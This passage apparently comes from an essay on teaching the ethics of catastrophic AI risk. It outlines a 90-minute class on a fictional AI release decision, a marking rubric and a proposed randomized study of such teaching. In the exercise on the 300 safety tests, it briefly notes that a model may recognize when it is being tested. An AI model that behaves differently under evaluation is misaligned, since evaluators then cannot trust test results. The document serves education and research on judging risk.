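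Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most British participants thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% was worse than the step from 80% to everyone, and only 23% thought the second step was worse. That figure was 50% after a short reminder that survivors could recover and humanity could have a long future, and 37% among Oxford students who got no reminder.

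Some philosophers also care mainly about the people who would die, so the majority view isn't a mistake. But the effect of the reminder suggests that many participants hadn't thought about future generations. A lecturer can raise the question of future generations without telling students how to answer it.

### A 90-minute class on the release case

A class exercise could use several of these findings. Students first read a one-page description of the company's model, which would save 100,000 lives through better medicine. They read about the three safeguards and learn that the model passed 300 safety tests and that a rival expects to release something similar in three months. The page doesn't mention catastrophe. Each student then has ten minutes to write down what she would need to know before recommending a release. Many will list bias, privacy and cost, which are sensible concerns, but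 nothing else.

For the next 20 minutes, pairs of students compare the racing case with the three-valve factory and try to write one sentence that fits both. Some will write that managers take too many risks, which doesn't explain what was wrong with the evidence. A better answer is that a reassuring figure left out something important. The lecturer then asks them to apply their sentence to the safeguards, and some pairs will still multiply three one-in-a-hundred chances together.

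The exercise on the 300 tests takes 15 minutes. Students calculate what 300 passes would show about valves, and the lecturer asks what they would have to assume to draw the same conclusion about the model. Some students will conclude that testing is useless once they learn that a model may recognize a test. Those students should try to name a fault that the tests would have caught.

The lecturer waits until now to hand out two estimates of the chance that the model kills everyone. The company's is one in a million and an outside reviewer's is one in a thousand. Groups spend another 15 minutes working out the expected deaths, which are a thousand times higher on the reviewer's estimate. Some will average the two estimates and stop. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000 and the geometric mean about 1 in 32,000, so the choice of average changes the result sixteenfold. A more useful response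 is to notice that the break-even point, 1 in 80,000, lies between the two estimates, and to ask what evidence could show which is closer to the truth.

Somebody will probably say that the model might also cure cancer. Hansson discusses a similar claim, that nanotechnology could provide cheap desalination. He argues that the claim supports research in general, but not nanotechnology in particular unless somebody can outline how it would work. The group should ask what makes this model more likely to find a cure than a narrower, safer one.

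The class spends the next 15 minutes on the rival. Two students speak for a patient waiting for treatment and a farmer who will never use either model. Half of the remaining students act as the company's board and half as the rival's, and the boards decide without consulting each other. Someone will probably argue that the company adds no danger because the rival will go ahead anyway. That argument is much stronger if both models have the same flaw than if their risks are independent.

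In the last 15 minutes, each student writes a recommendation, the best argument against it, and a finding that would change her mind. She may recommend a limited release or more testing, and the lecturer grades her reasons.

| What the lecturer marks | A strong answer for releasing | A strong answer for waiting | A weak answer for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Explains why the lower estimate is better supported | Explains what the tests could have missed | Picks the estimate that suits the conclusion |
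| Losses | Counts the deaths if the model is dangerous | Counts the patients who die during the delay | Mentions losses on one side only |
| People exposed | Explains what the farmer would get in return | Explains what the company owes the patient | Assumes that everyone would agree |
| Changing her mind | Names a test result that would stop the release | Names a test result that would allow it | Can't think of anything |

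Students may still suspect that the lecturer wants them to be cautious. She can show them two anonymous answers that reached opposite conclusions and both earned top marks. If students who would wait get higher marks on average, they may have reasoned better, or the lecturer may have been rewarding her own opinion. A colleague should re-mark a sample to check.

### A study that would test it

To test whether such teaching works, researchers could randomly assign engineering students to three groups. The first would learn the usual ethics of risk, the second would learn that plus the additions about AI, and the third would spend equal time on an unrelated topic, such as patents.

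Six weeks later, in a different course and without warning, all the students would advise on two unfamiliar cases, one about a dam and one about a company that plans to let AI agents do most of its research. Neither description would mention ethics or catastrophe. If the usual teaching helped with the dam but not with the AI company, students would not be applying its lessons to AI. If only the group with the additions did well on the AI case, students would need to learn about AI as well as about risk.

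The researchers should also give students versions of the AI case that vary the worst outcome (a thousand deaths or extinction) and the evidence of danger (strong or nearly absent). Well-taught students should respond to both differences, whatever they recommend. If a course made them equally cautious about every version, it would have taught them to fear AI but not how to judge its risks.

Markers would not know which group a student belonged to. The researchers would need about 200 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the racing study. Most departments could not recruit that many in a year, so several universities would have to take part.
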